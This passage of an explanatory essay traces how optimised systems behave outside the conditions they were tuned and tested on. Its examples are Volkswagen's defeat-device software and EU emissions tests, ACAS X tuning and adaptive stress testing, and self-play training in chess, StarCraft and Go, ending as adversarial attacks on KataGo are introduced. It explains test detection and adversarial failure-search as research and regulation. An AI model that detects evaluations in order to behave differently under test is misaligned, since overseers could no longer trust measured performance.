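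An engine calibrated to the NEDC emits more on the road because drivers run it at combinations of speed and torque that the test doesn't cover. At any given engine speed and torque, it uses the same settings on the road as on the test rollers, so this difference can arise without software that detects the test. Volkswagen's software could make emissions differ between the rollers and the road even at the same engine speed and torque.

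Because of that difference, an inspector can catch the deception by repeating the official speed trace with a change that should hardly affect an engine whose software doesn't detect tests, such as driving on a track instead of on rollers. If emissions rise sharply, the software is probably reacting to the test itself. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* outlines a similar seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in calibration by testing the vehicle, without access to the code.

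Engine code is hard to read, and understanding its structure may not be enough to detect cheating. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* reports that researchers who analysed the Volkswagen software found that manufacturers switched on the deceptive function by entering particular parameters, so the deception was partly in the calibration.

US rules, quoted in *Volkswagen's emissions cheating scandal has a long, complicated history* (2017), define a *defeat device* as one that makes emissions control less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. A device can therefore be illegal even if it never detects a test. The rules make exceptions, including for conditions that the official test substantially covers and for measures needed to protect the vehicle from damage or accident.

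Cars can legally reduce emissions control in some conditions. Many have software that does so when they climb a steep hill or pull a heavy load, as Scientific American explained after Volkswagen's admission. In its view, Volkswagen went beyond what was allowed by using such software to deceive the regulator during certification. Other manufacturers whose diesels failed the European road tests said their software fell within the exemptions. In the US, many earlier disputes ended in settlements without an admission of guilt, so courts had few chances to define exactly what was legal.

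In 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that software which detects test conditions in order to improve emissions control is a defeat device, even if the same improvement sometimes occurs in normal driving. The court also ruled that preventing an engine from ageing or clogging does not justify using such a device.

In 2022, the court ruled on some Volkswagen group diesels that used full exhaust recirculation, which reduces nitrogen oxides, only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. The software did not have to detect the test, because the NEDC took place at 20 to 30 °C, always within that temperature range. The court held that this too was a defeat device. A manufacturer could justify the device only if it was strictly necessary to prevent an immediate risk of damage or accident, and not at all if it would have to operate for most of the year.

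These rulings apply less clearly to an ordinary calibration. A map that gradually becomes dirtier outside the tested cells may pollute about as much as one with a switch, but it has no switch for an inspector to find. Changing the test addresses this problem better than prosecuting individual designs, because it changes the optimiser's target.

### A harder test to tune for

Like the NEDC, the WLTP, which the EU phased in from 2017, is a fixed speed trace driven in a laboratory. It covers more of the engine's range, so a manufacturer has to make more cells clean and efficient. For nitrogen oxides and other pollutants, the EU added a *real driving emissions* test, in which a car carries portable measuring equipment on public roads. Traffic and route vary between drives, so the engineer no longer knows the weights $\omega_c$ in the calibration formula and has to keep emissions low in every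 cell that a permitted drive might reach. The rules still limit the temperature, altitude and driving style, so some conditions remain outside the test.

National authorities must also test cars already in use to verify their official CO₂ figures, according to a European Commission report. This makes it riskier to prepare a special car for the first test, because the cars tested later come from ordinary owners.

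The 2017 review predicted that the new laboratory test, the WLTP, would close about half of the CO₂ gap. The Commission's first meter data matched that prediction, and the German drivers' records showed an even larger reduction at first. The gap narrowed mainly because the WLTP gave higher, more realistic official figures for similar cars, so the reduction doesn't show that cars became cleaner.

The gap has since widened again, though how much is uncertain. In the meter data it rose by only about one percentage point in two years. Part of the increase in the German records from 2018 may have come from manufacturers no longer inflating their test results. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* warned that manufacturers would inflate their first WLTP results, because the EU would calculate later targets as reductions from that starting point. If they did, the gap of 8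 per cent in 2018 was artificially small.

Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions from new cars fell by 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023, compared with an official fall of 28 per cent. They put the real fall at only 1 per cent when fully electric cars are excluded, but this may be too pessimistic because their data source changed. For 2018 they used the German drivers' records, and from 2021 the on-board meters, which give a gap between real and official emissions about seven percentage points larger. This change alone makes the later cars look worse and could hide a fall of several per cent.

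The meters record fuel, electricity and distance, so they can't show whether the on-road test has fixed the problem with nitrogen oxides. For CO₂, the regulator could use their data to include road performance in the target. The Commission has to assess a mechanism that would adjust manufacturers' CO₂ results or targets if the gap between laboratory and road emissions grows. A manufacturer would then gain nothing from an improvement that appeared only in the laboratory. The EU also plans to revise the share of driving that plug-in hybrids are assumed to do on electricity in 2027.

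### Hybrid controllers on unfamiliar driving cycles

Road data mix the effects of tuning with those of drivers and weather. Simulated hybrid cars allow a cleaner test, because researchers can tune a controller on one speed trace and run the same car on another. A hybrid's *energy management* sets how much power comes from the engine and how much from the battery at each moment. The best split depends on what comes next. Using the battery freely makes sense before a long descent that will recharge it, but not before a climb. Tuning on one trace can fit the controller to the timing of that trace's hills, stops or fast sections, which doesn't help on another trip.

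*Adaptive Energy Management for Real Driving Conditions via Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this a known difficulty and adds that fuel use can even rise if the strategy doesn't match the cycle.

*Mixed-Integer Optimal Control via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes *TD3AQ*, a controller trained by reinforcement learning on one driving cycle and tested on three others. On those three, its cost averaged 5.26 per cent above the best possible, calculated with the entire trip known in advance. The other learned controllers did worse. Some of the 5.26 per cent may not be due to the change of cycle, since a controller without advance knowledge of the trip would probably fall short of the best possible on its training cycle too.

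A few per cent is still large compared with the gains from such controllers. In *Towards Optimal Energy Management Strategy for Hybrid Electric Vehicle with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a learned controller for a simulated BMW i3 with a small petrol engine used 2.92 kWh on the WLTP cycle after ten rounds of training, about 5 per cent less than the 3.07 kWh used by a rule-based controller. The researchers also tested their controllers on cycles not used in training. They report energy use similar to or lower than that of the rule-based controller on three of the five cycles in the study. They take this as proof that the method is generally applicable, but success on three cycles supports a narrower claim.

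*Human-like Energy Management Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Historical Driving Experiences* (2020) used recordings of real trips instead of official cycles. A controller that drew on past driving data used less fuel than two other learned controllers on a trip left out of training. This result doesn't show whether any of the three would beat a simple rule on an unfamiliar trip.

In the TD3AQ study, all the learned controllers, including TD3AQ, broke their operating limits more often on new cycles than on the training cycle. The average of 5.26 per cent doesn't include these violations. Training penalised them, which taught the controllers to avoid them in familiar driving but did not guarantee that they would do so in other conditions.

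## Aircraft collision avoidance: optimised logic and the search for its failures

Penalties also guide the optimiser behind the newest software that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. Collisions are so rare that ordinary simulations and flight tests seldom show how one would happen, so researchers used a second optimiser to search for failures in simulation.

A collision-avoidance system is the last protection after flight planning and air traffic control. It tracks nearby aircraft and, in the final minute before a possible collision, can issue a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute". TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which airliners have carried since the 1990s, follows rules that people wrote and adjusted by hand. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), looks up its advice in a table that a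 computer optimised.

### From rules to a table

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of the TCAS rules. The software extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close, the software compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then issues the mildest advisory in that direction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Many more rules deal with sensor errors and with when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory.

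Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its advice. But its rules interact, so a small change can have effects that are hard to predict. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that version 7.1 changed little but took nearly six years to develop and validate. They also note that over 80 per cent of recorded TCAS alerts in the US occurred during normal operations.

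The ACAS X table gives an expected cost for every advisory in every situation. In the version that replaces TCAS, a situation consists of the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are horizontally close. Engineers supply two things, a model of how probable each next situation is and a set of costs for collisions, alerts, reversals and so on. A method called *dynamic programming* then starts from the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards:

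$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The cost $Q$ of advisory $a$ in situation $s$ is its immediate cost $c$ plus the average cost of what follows, assuming the best choice at every later step.

Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 10 for an advisory. If waiting leaves a 1 in 2,000 chance of a near collision and climbing now leaves 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is 5 points for waiting and 11 for climbing, ignoring any later advisories, so it is better to wait. If the chances later rise to 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, the expected penalty is 50 for waiting and 15 for climbing, so the pilot gets an advisory. If the penalty for an advisory were 50, the expected penalty for climbing would be 55 and the software would still wait.

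Sensor readings during flight leave the exact situation uncertain, so ACAS X averages each advisory's penalty over several possible situations, weighted by their probability, and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

Dynamic programming finds the best table for the given model and costs, apart from errors caused by dividing situations into a grid. It calculates averages instead of estimating them from samples, so this step has no selection bias towards tables that scored well by chance. But any error in the model affects the table, and the engineers still have to choose the costs, which are the design parameters here.

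### Tuning the costs

Holland and colleagues describe how the team tuned nine versions of the table over fifteen months. For each version, the team ran simulated encounters, compared the results with TCAS, and changed the costs by hand or with an optimiser. They estimated safety from millions of encounters generated by a statistical model. To measure alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded around busy US airports.

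The first version was safer than TCAS but reversed its advice nearly five times as often. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds, which no pilot could have followed, and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. Later versions reversed less often than TCAS.

The table below compares ACAS X with TCAS. A *near mid-air collision* occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The 2018 figures come from *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), which took them from unpublished material of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

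| Measure | 2013 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of near mid-air collision | 59% lower | 20%, 17% and 54% lower on three sets of encounters |
| Alerts | 59% lower in the abstract, 50% in the text | 52% lower |
| Alerts that require a climb or descent | 28% lower | – |
| Reversals | 65 to 68% lower | 46% lower |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% lower | 51% lower |
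| Advisories strengthened later | 6% higher | – |

Chance is unlikely to explain the 20 per cent reduction in risk. The figure comes from about six million simulated encounters, which would include roughly 1,300 near collisions with TCAS and 1,040 with ACAS X if every encounter counted equally.

The fall from 59 to 20 per cent is harder to explain, because both figures appear to come from the same encounter model. Neither source gives a reason, but developers may have accepted less safety in later versions to reduce alerts or meet other requirements, or the tests may have used different assumptions about equipment or pilots.

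Assumptions about pilots can easily have an effect this large. In 2013, TCAS left 3.6 per cent of the near collisions that would have happened without any system, and ACAS X left 1.48 per cent. If one pilot in ten ignored the advisory, and nothing else then prevented the near collision, TCAS would leave $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.036$, or about 13.2 per cent, and ACAS X about 11.3 per cent. With the same table, ACAS X would then leave 14 per cent fewer near collisions than TCAS, instead of 59 per cent fewer.

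### What the encounter model leaves out

An *encounter model* is a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are close together. The main US model is based on nine months of radar recordings that covered much of the country. One part randomly samples starting positions, speeds and headings, preserving the correlations between them (aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example). Another part samples the changes in speed, climb and turn at each later step. Engineers can use the model to generate as many new encounters as they need.

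Simulating more encounters doesn't add behaviour that the radar recordings lacked. Unusual manoeuvres are rare in nine months of data, so the model's estimates of their probability are uncertain. The radar model also covers aircraft in contact with controllers, but gliders, balloons and small drones need separate models.

A different model generates pilots' responses to advisories, usually assuming that they comply fully after a fixed delay. But pilots' actual responses often don't exactly match those TCAS is designed for, which reduces its safety benefit, according to the *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research. The partnership therefore tested successive versions of ACAS X with both the standard pilot model and a "typical" one based on observed responses.

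### Recorded traffic and flight tests

The recorded encounters reflect real traffic, but they favour ACAS X in the comparison of alerts. They come from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so TCAS alerted in most of them. A new system that alerted just as often, but in different encounters, would appear to alert less on this set. A fairer set would also include encounters in which only ACAS X alerts. Some of the reduction is probably real, though. Holland and colleagues mapped where each system alerts when two level aircraft approach head-on, and the region was much smaller for ACAS X.

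They also tuned and evaluated ACAS X on the same recordings. With so many encounters and relatively few cost parameters to adjust, selection bias should be small. Transfer to other airspace is a bigger concern. About 51 per cent of the recorded TCAS alerts involved aircraft that visual procedures keep only 500 feet apart vertically, and ACAS X cut these by 67 per cent. That cut equals roughly 34 per cent of all recorded alerts and makes up more than half of the total reduction. Holland and colleagues say that such procedures are rare outside the US. The EU research database CORDIS reports that a later European evaluation, which used its own encounter model, confirmed operational benefits, but that the results might lead to a proposal to change ACAS X.

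Flight tests checked other parts of the system. Katz and colleagues report that the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns and used the results to correct the simulation tools and find performance problems. Ordinary airline pilots then used the system across the US for nine months, which led to changes in the tracking software and the *traffic alert*, a milder warning that prompts pilots to look for another aircraft.

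None of these flights could measure collision risk, because the scripted encounters had to keep the aircraft safely apart. Airliners worldwide have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours and fly about 75 million hours a year, so even the entire fleet averages only one collision in nearly nine years. The claim that ACAS X reduces collisions therefore depends on simulation.

### Adaptive stress testing

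Random simulation is also inefficient when failures are rare. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near collision, engineers must simulate billions of encounters to estimate the risk reliably. With *importance sampling*, they simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and give each one less weight to compensate. This improves the risk estimate, but designers also want to know how failures happen.

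*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find the most probable way for a system to fail. Lee and colleagues applied it to development versions of ACAS X.

1. The simulator places two aircraft on courses that are likely to bring them close together. Both carry ACAS X.
2. At each simulated second, the search chooses a *seed*, a number that determines what the simulator's random number generator produces. This sets the pilots' next changes in speed, climb and turn.
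3. The simulator moves the aircraft, runs ACAS X and reports how probable those changes were. It also reports whether a near mid-air collision occurred and how close the aircraft came.
4. At the end of the encounter, the search receives a reward based on these reports.
5. The search repeats the process thousands of times. It returns more often to sequences of seeds that earned high rewards but keeps trying new ones, and it saves the best sequence.

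The total reward is

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if a near mid-air collision occurs,} \\ -d & \text{if not,} \end{cases}$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance at time $t$, $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft and $R$ is a bonus. The distance term helps early in the search, because a narrow miss scores better than a wide one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if $R$ is large enough, the highest reward goes to the most probable path that ends in a near collision. Without the probability term, the search could simply make one pilot swerve into the other at the last moment, which would tell the designers little.

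The search controls only the seeds, so it doesn't need access to the inner workings of ACAS X. This mattered because the FAA had supplied the software only as a compiled program.

### What the search found

The search used 2,000 simulated runs from each of 100 starting positions and found near collisions from 18 of those positions. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. The search was designed to cause failures and the starting positions were already dangerous, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate.

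Most of the failures had several causes. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so an instruction to climb sent the now lower aircraft towards the other. In others, an aircraft turned or descended very fast, or a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory before complying. Lee and colleagues judged these encounters extremely unlikely, and noted that their simulator left out the effect of traffic alerts, which should make some sudden manoeuvres even rarer in reality.

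With three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In the most important kind, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got the same instruction, so they came closer without gaining vertical separation. The search found this fault without being directed towards it, but the developers already knew about it, and the teams for both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it.

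Lee and colleagues then looked for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. This *differential* search runs two simulators with the same seeds, one for each system. A near collision under ACAS X adds a bonus to the search's score, and one under TCAS subtracts the same amount. They used a later version of ACAS X and 2,700 starting positions, and kept the ten best paths from each position. They also swapped the systems and searched for encounters in which only TCAS fails.

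| Failure sought | Paths with a near collision, out of 27,000 | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

The search found more failures for TCAS, as earlier random simulations had, and Lee and colleagues found this reassuring. But these counts are weak evidence of relative safety, because paths from the same starting position may be very similar, and a nearly impossible encounter counts as much as a more probable one.

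In three individual encounters, ACAS X did worse than TCAS. In the first, one aircraft was climbing and the other was descending towards it, both at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS issued no advisory, and there was no near collision. ACAS X advised both pilots to level off, but they could not respond before the aircraft crossed in altitude, and its next, stronger advisory brought them back together. In the second, an aircraft was climbing fast as it turned, and in the third, both aircraft were turning towards each other. TCAS alerted earlier in both and prevented a near collision, while ACAS X waited too long. It waits because of the penalties the engineers chose, and waiting also helps it avoid many unnecessary alerts. The engineers could make it alert earlier, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic.

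Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, who used them to assess the remaining risk. Lee and colleagues say the results contributed to the case for certification. They don't report a before-and-after test of any repair, so the study doesn't show how much the search improved the design. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists ACAS X and TCAS as the only collision avoidance systems currently mandated in Europe.

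### Failures the search can miss

The search could not find every kind of failure because it controlled only some of the disturbances. The simulated sensors had no noise, and every pilot followed advisories perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three for later ones. The simulator therefore could not produce a collision caused by a faulty altitude reading. It also could not reproduce the best-known failure involving TCAS, the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, in which the pilots of one aircraft followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory.

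Letting the search vary sensor noise and pilot compliance would remove this restriction. But engineers would then have to estimate how often and in what way pilots disobey. Without those estimates, the search could not separate probable failures from absurd ones.

A search that finds nothing doesn't show that a system is safe. For 82 of the 100 pairs of aircraft, the search found no near collision, but Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. It found more near collisions when given more computing time. Unlike an unsuccessful adaptive search, random simulation can put an upper limit on the rate of near collisions. If three million randomly drawn encounters contained no near collision, the true rate under that encounter model would very probably be below one in a million.

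*Formal verification* can prove that a particular failure is impossible, but only under stated assumptions and usually for a simplified model or part of the system. Researchers have used it on neural networks that store a compressed version of the ACAS X table. For example, a program can check that the network always advises a climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below.

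Adjusting the costs until all 18 encounters end safely makes those encounters part of the scenario set, which weakens them as a test, just as retuning a torpedo after a failed check weakens that check. A better check is to repeat the search from new starting positions and rerun the full set of simulated encounters to see whether the repair caused collisions or alerts elsewhere. Developers can also use the differential search to compare the repaired logic with the old version instead of with TCAS. Repeating the search after every repair adapts the test to the current design, although the search still can't go beyond the disturbances in the simulator.

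The structure of ACAS X offers some protection against narrow repairs, because changing the general penalty for an alert or a reversal affects many entries in the table, which makes it hard to fix one encounter without changing others. But engineers can also add penalties that the system applies during flight in particular situations, for instance to discourage descents near the ground. These make narrow repairs easier, so it is more important to search again for failures after adding them.

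### New aircraft and other systems

Recent versions of ACAS X for drones and helicopters have to work with less data. They also advise turns, because these aircraft often can't climb or descend as fast as an airliner. Katz and colleagues explain that turns make coordination harder. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best choice is less clear.

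The collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 showed the limits of the older system, TCAS. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters with a version called ACAS Xr.

They also report that researchers have extended adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars, flight management systems and language models. The 2026 search for bandwidth sequences that Pensieve handles badly uses a similar idea. In all these fields, the ranking of failures depends on how well the simulator's probabilities match reality. New kinds of aircraft may have too few recordings to estimate those probabilities, and Katz and colleagues say engineers must then rely on expert knowledge. If the experts wrongly consider a manoeuvre almost impossible, the search will rank failures that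 depend on it as improbable, and designers may ignore them.

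## Training against varied and hostile opponents: sorting networks, chess, Go and StarCraft

Adaptive stress testing attacks a design that engineers have already finished. They can also make the attack part of the tuning, as Larham suggested when he proposed optimising a target's tactics along with the torpedo's. The optimiser then scores each candidate against opponents that vary, or that improve as the candidate improves. The choice of opponents can decide which design wins, as in this invented example:

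| Opponent | Design A succeeds | Design B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 80% |
| Second | 40% | 70% |
| Third | 30% | 65% |
| Average | 55% | 72% |
| Worst case | 30% | 65% |

An engineer who tests only against the first opponent will choose A. Both the average and the worst case favour B.

The average depends on how often the system meets each opponent. If the second and third are equally common, A has the better average when the first makes up more than about 68 per cent of encounters. The average and the worst case can also favour different designs. A design that succeeded 98, 85 and 40 per cent of the time would average 74 per cent, which is higher than B's average, but its worst result would be 25 points lower than B's. The average suits conditions that don't react to the design, such as weather. The worst case is the better guide against an enemy who knows the design's weakness,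 because that enemy will use the worst tactic every time. Neither figure accounts for any opponent the engineer left out.

### Going in circles

Writing opponents by hand is slow, so many projects use self-play. In the simplest version, each new design trains only against the one before it. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can fail. If the first design always plays rock, the optimiser finds paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats the previous one, but after three rounds the optimiser is back where it started.

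Keeping the old versions as opponents can break the cycle. Against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, every move has the same average result, so no move can exploit it. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this mixture is the game's only equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A method that collects strategies one at a time must therefore find all three before it reaches the equilibrium. In a game with billions of strategies, it may never find all the ones it needs.

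### Tests that evolve

An early success with evolving opponents used test cases as the opponents. A *sorting network* is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the values in two positions if they are in the wrong order. Shorter lists are better, provided they still sort every input. For 16 values, the best published design needed 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 by 1969.

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved populations of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations. All started with the 32 comparisons that open most of the best known networks, so people had in effect designed about half of each one. The program scored each network by the share of inputs it sorted correctly, which could be estimated from a random sample of inputs, and let the better-scoring half reproduce. The best network the program found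 had 65 comparisons.

Hillis saw two reasons for the disappointing result. Once a fairly good network had spread through the population, further progress usually required changes that made the network worse at first. Also, after a few generations nearly every surviving network passed most of the tests, so those tests no longer showed which networks were better.

He therefore evolved the tests as well. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 inputs that scored a point for every input that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage. The population kept changing after tens of thousands of generations. The best network had 61 comparisons, four fewer than before but one more than the best hand-made design.

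Hillis says the runs with evolving tests were consistently better and faster, but he reports only the best network from each method and doesn't give the number of runs. He also tried changing the tests over time or from place to place without evolving them, but doesn't report those results in detail. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from hostile tests and how much from variety alone.

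Sorting also differs from most engineering problems because a network can be tested completely. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any input, so testing a 16-value network on all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ such sequences shows whether it works. The evolving tests helped the optimiser find a shorter network, but nobody had to rely on them as evidence that the network would work on untested inputs.

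Hostile tests can also be so hard that every candidate fails all of them. The scores then give the optimiser no direction, a problem researchers call *disengagement*. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) tackled this by making the parasites less aggressive, and its results on sorting networks suggest that this can help. Pagie and Mitchell found evidence that exploitation during co-evolution can make high-quality strategies less general.

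### How Stockfish tuned its parameters

Stockfish's developers have tuned the chess program's design parameters on a very large scale. The program looks ahead through possible moves and gives each resulting position a value. Until 2020, it calculated that value with a formula that experts based on chess concepts such as king safety. The formula contained many constants, and nobody could work out their best settings by reasoning.

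The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish's Tuning Method* explains the basic step with one parameter whose current value is 100. A version of the program set to 80 plays a match against one set to 120. If 120 wins, the value moves up slightly. The gap has to be large enough to affect the results, but small enough that they remain a fair guide to how values between the two would perform. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the project's shared testing system tunes parameters with the method that Reardon and colleagues used for missiles. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes each evaluation as a small match.

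Winning these matches isn't enough for new values to enter the program. They also have to beat the current version in fresh games, under a *sequential test* that continues until the evidence is strong enough either way. The test tracks

$$\text{LLR} = \ln \frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{the new version is stronger by a set amount})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{it is no stronger})}.$$

The new version passes if this figure reaches about 2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, the limits correspond to an error rate of about 5 per cent in each direction.

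Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220108-0744* (2022) records a typical case. A new version with a few tuned evaluation parameters passed tests of 61,960 fast games and 79,408 slower games. It won 16,640 of the fast games, lost 16,316 and drew the rest, for a score of 50.3 per cent. In the slower games it scored 50.2 per cent. A match of a few hundred games could not have detected an improvement that small.

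Testing on fresh games removes the selection bias from tuning, apart from a small overestimate because a sequential test tends to stop during a lucky run. The slower games also test whether a gain survives when both sides have more time. But the opponent is still a nearly identical copy of Stockfish, so a change that exploits a pattern specific to Stockfish's play could pass both tests and be useless against other programs.

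### Larham's chess comparison

Matches against different programs provide that missing check, and Larham used one to estimate how well an automatically tuned torpedo would perform. In the final of the 2018–19 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network trained by self-play, by 50.5 to 49.5. Larham considered the two equal in strength and extended the result to torpedoes, "rather cavalierly" in his words.

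Stockfish won 10 games, lost 9 and drew 81, which supports his claim that the programs were nearly equal, but only roughly. Luck alone would typically change the score of such a match by about two points, so either program could have been modestly stronger.

The larger problem is that Larham treats Stockfish as the hand-tuned side, although its developers had been using automatic tuning and testing for years. Stockfish had a hand-written structure and automatically tuned constants, so it was closer to the torpedo software Larham proposed than to the traditional kind he wanted to replace. The match therefore compared an automatically tuned program with a neural network, and provides little evidence of how automatic tuning compares with tuning by hand.

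Chess is also unusually well suited to learning from simulation. Its rules can be programmed exactly, so the simulated game has no reality gap, and the opponent can't do anything the rules don't allow. A torpedo simulator, by contrast, has to approximate sonar, currents and an enemy who may carry unknown equipment.

The near equality did not last. Leela won the championship's finals in May 2019 and April 2020. Stockfish 12, released later in 2020, added a small neural network, trained on evaluations of millions of positions, alongside the hand-written formula. Version 16.1 removed the formula completely. According to a Lichess forum post, apparently copied from the project's documentation, the old evaluation is about 250 rating points weaker than the new one. With that gap, the weaker side would score about 19 per cent of the points.

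Larham had noticed in 2019 that improving the hand-tuned program took much more effort than letting Leela continue its self-play, and this proved a better guide than the match score. But Stockfish still looks ahead with a hand-designed search, and it has won every final of the championship's main league since Leela's last victory. Like the video controller Fugu, it kept a hand-designed planner and learned the component that people found hardest to write. A torpedo team could do the same only if its customer accepted a learned component that nobody can read.

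### Players from another training run

Chess programs of different origins meet in public tournaments, but most systems trained by self-play only ever meet their own training partners. Lanctot and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained pairs of agents several times on the same task, changing only the starting point of the random number generator, and then paired agents from different runs. If $\bar D$ is the average score of agents that trained together and $\bar O$ is the average for agents that did not, the proportional loss is

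$$R = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

The main task was laser tag, in which each agent sees only part of a map and scores by hitting the other with a beam. In *gathering*, agents collect apples, and in *pathfind*, both score when each has reached its destination. The table gives the two agents' combined score. The second method trains agents against mixtures of other agents. The losses are calculated from the averages with the formula above. Lanctot and colleagues give different losses for the second laser-tag map, 62.5 and 8.2 per cent, but these don't match their own averages.

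| Task | Ordinary training: same run | Other run | Loss | Mixtures: same run | Other run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, first map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Laser tag, second map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Laser tag, third map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 139.7 | 138.7 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | 90.2 | 91.5 | None |

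The large losses occurred even though the map, the rules and the training method stayed the same. Measuring only $\bar D$ would not have revealed them. The loss increased on larger maps, where agents saw less of what was happening and presumably relied more on what their partner usually did. Gathering and pathfind, which needed little coordination, showed almost no loss.

A low total score in laser tag doesn't prove that either agent played badly, because the score combines both agents' points. Agents that trained together may have met more often and so hit each other more. The figures are good evidence that behaviour depended on the training partner, but weaker evidence of how strong each agent was as an opponent.

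The mixture method generalises the remedy for rock-paper-scissors:

1. It starts with agents that act at random.
2. It measures how every agent in the collection scores against the others, and from this sets how often each should appear as an opponent.
3. It trains a new agent against that mixture, adds the agent to the collection and repeats.

For the games in the table, Lanctot and colleagues used a faster, approximate version that trains several levels of agents in parallel. On the third laser-tag map, the loss fell to 25 per cent with three levels, 16 per cent with five and 15 per cent with ten, so adding levels beyond five brought little benefit.

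Training with varied partners sometimes lowered scores. In pathfind, agents trained on mixtures of partners scored 17 per cent less with their usual partner than ordinary agents did, and 14 per cent less with an unfamiliar one. Transfer had hardly been a problem in that game, so the additional training had little to improve.

In a small version of poker, Lanctot and colleagues compared their method with another form of self-play that learns an average of past strategies. Agents trained with their method won more against a set of fixed opponents, but the other method eventually produced agents that were harder to exploit. An engineer's choice between them should depend on whether the system will face ordinary opponents or one determined to beat it.

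### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. StarCraft is partly circular, like rock-paper-scissors, because an army that defeats one kind of force may lose to another. Players also can't see most of what their opponent is building.

AlphaStar trained in a *league* that kept frozen copies of earlier agents. The *main agents*, intended for use, played against each other and the old copies, and played more often against the copies that still beat them. *Main exploiters* trained only against the current main agents. Their purpose was to find a weakness for the main agents to correct, so they did not have to be good players in general. *League exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

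Training against old copies in the league keeps the main agents from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies. The exploiters add strategies that ordinary self-play might never try, because those strategies do poorly against all opponents except the current agent. Training the exploiters is similar to the search for the most damaging opponent in Larham's torpedo proposal.

AlphaStar's success against people is only partial evidence that league training transfers to new conditions. Its agents learned to imitate recorded human games before they entered the league, so human play was already familiar to them. Strong results against people trying to win their own games also don't show how the finished agent would fare against an exploiter trained after the agent's training ended. Researchers have run that harsher test in Go.

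### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through self-play and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent trained only to beat KataGo.

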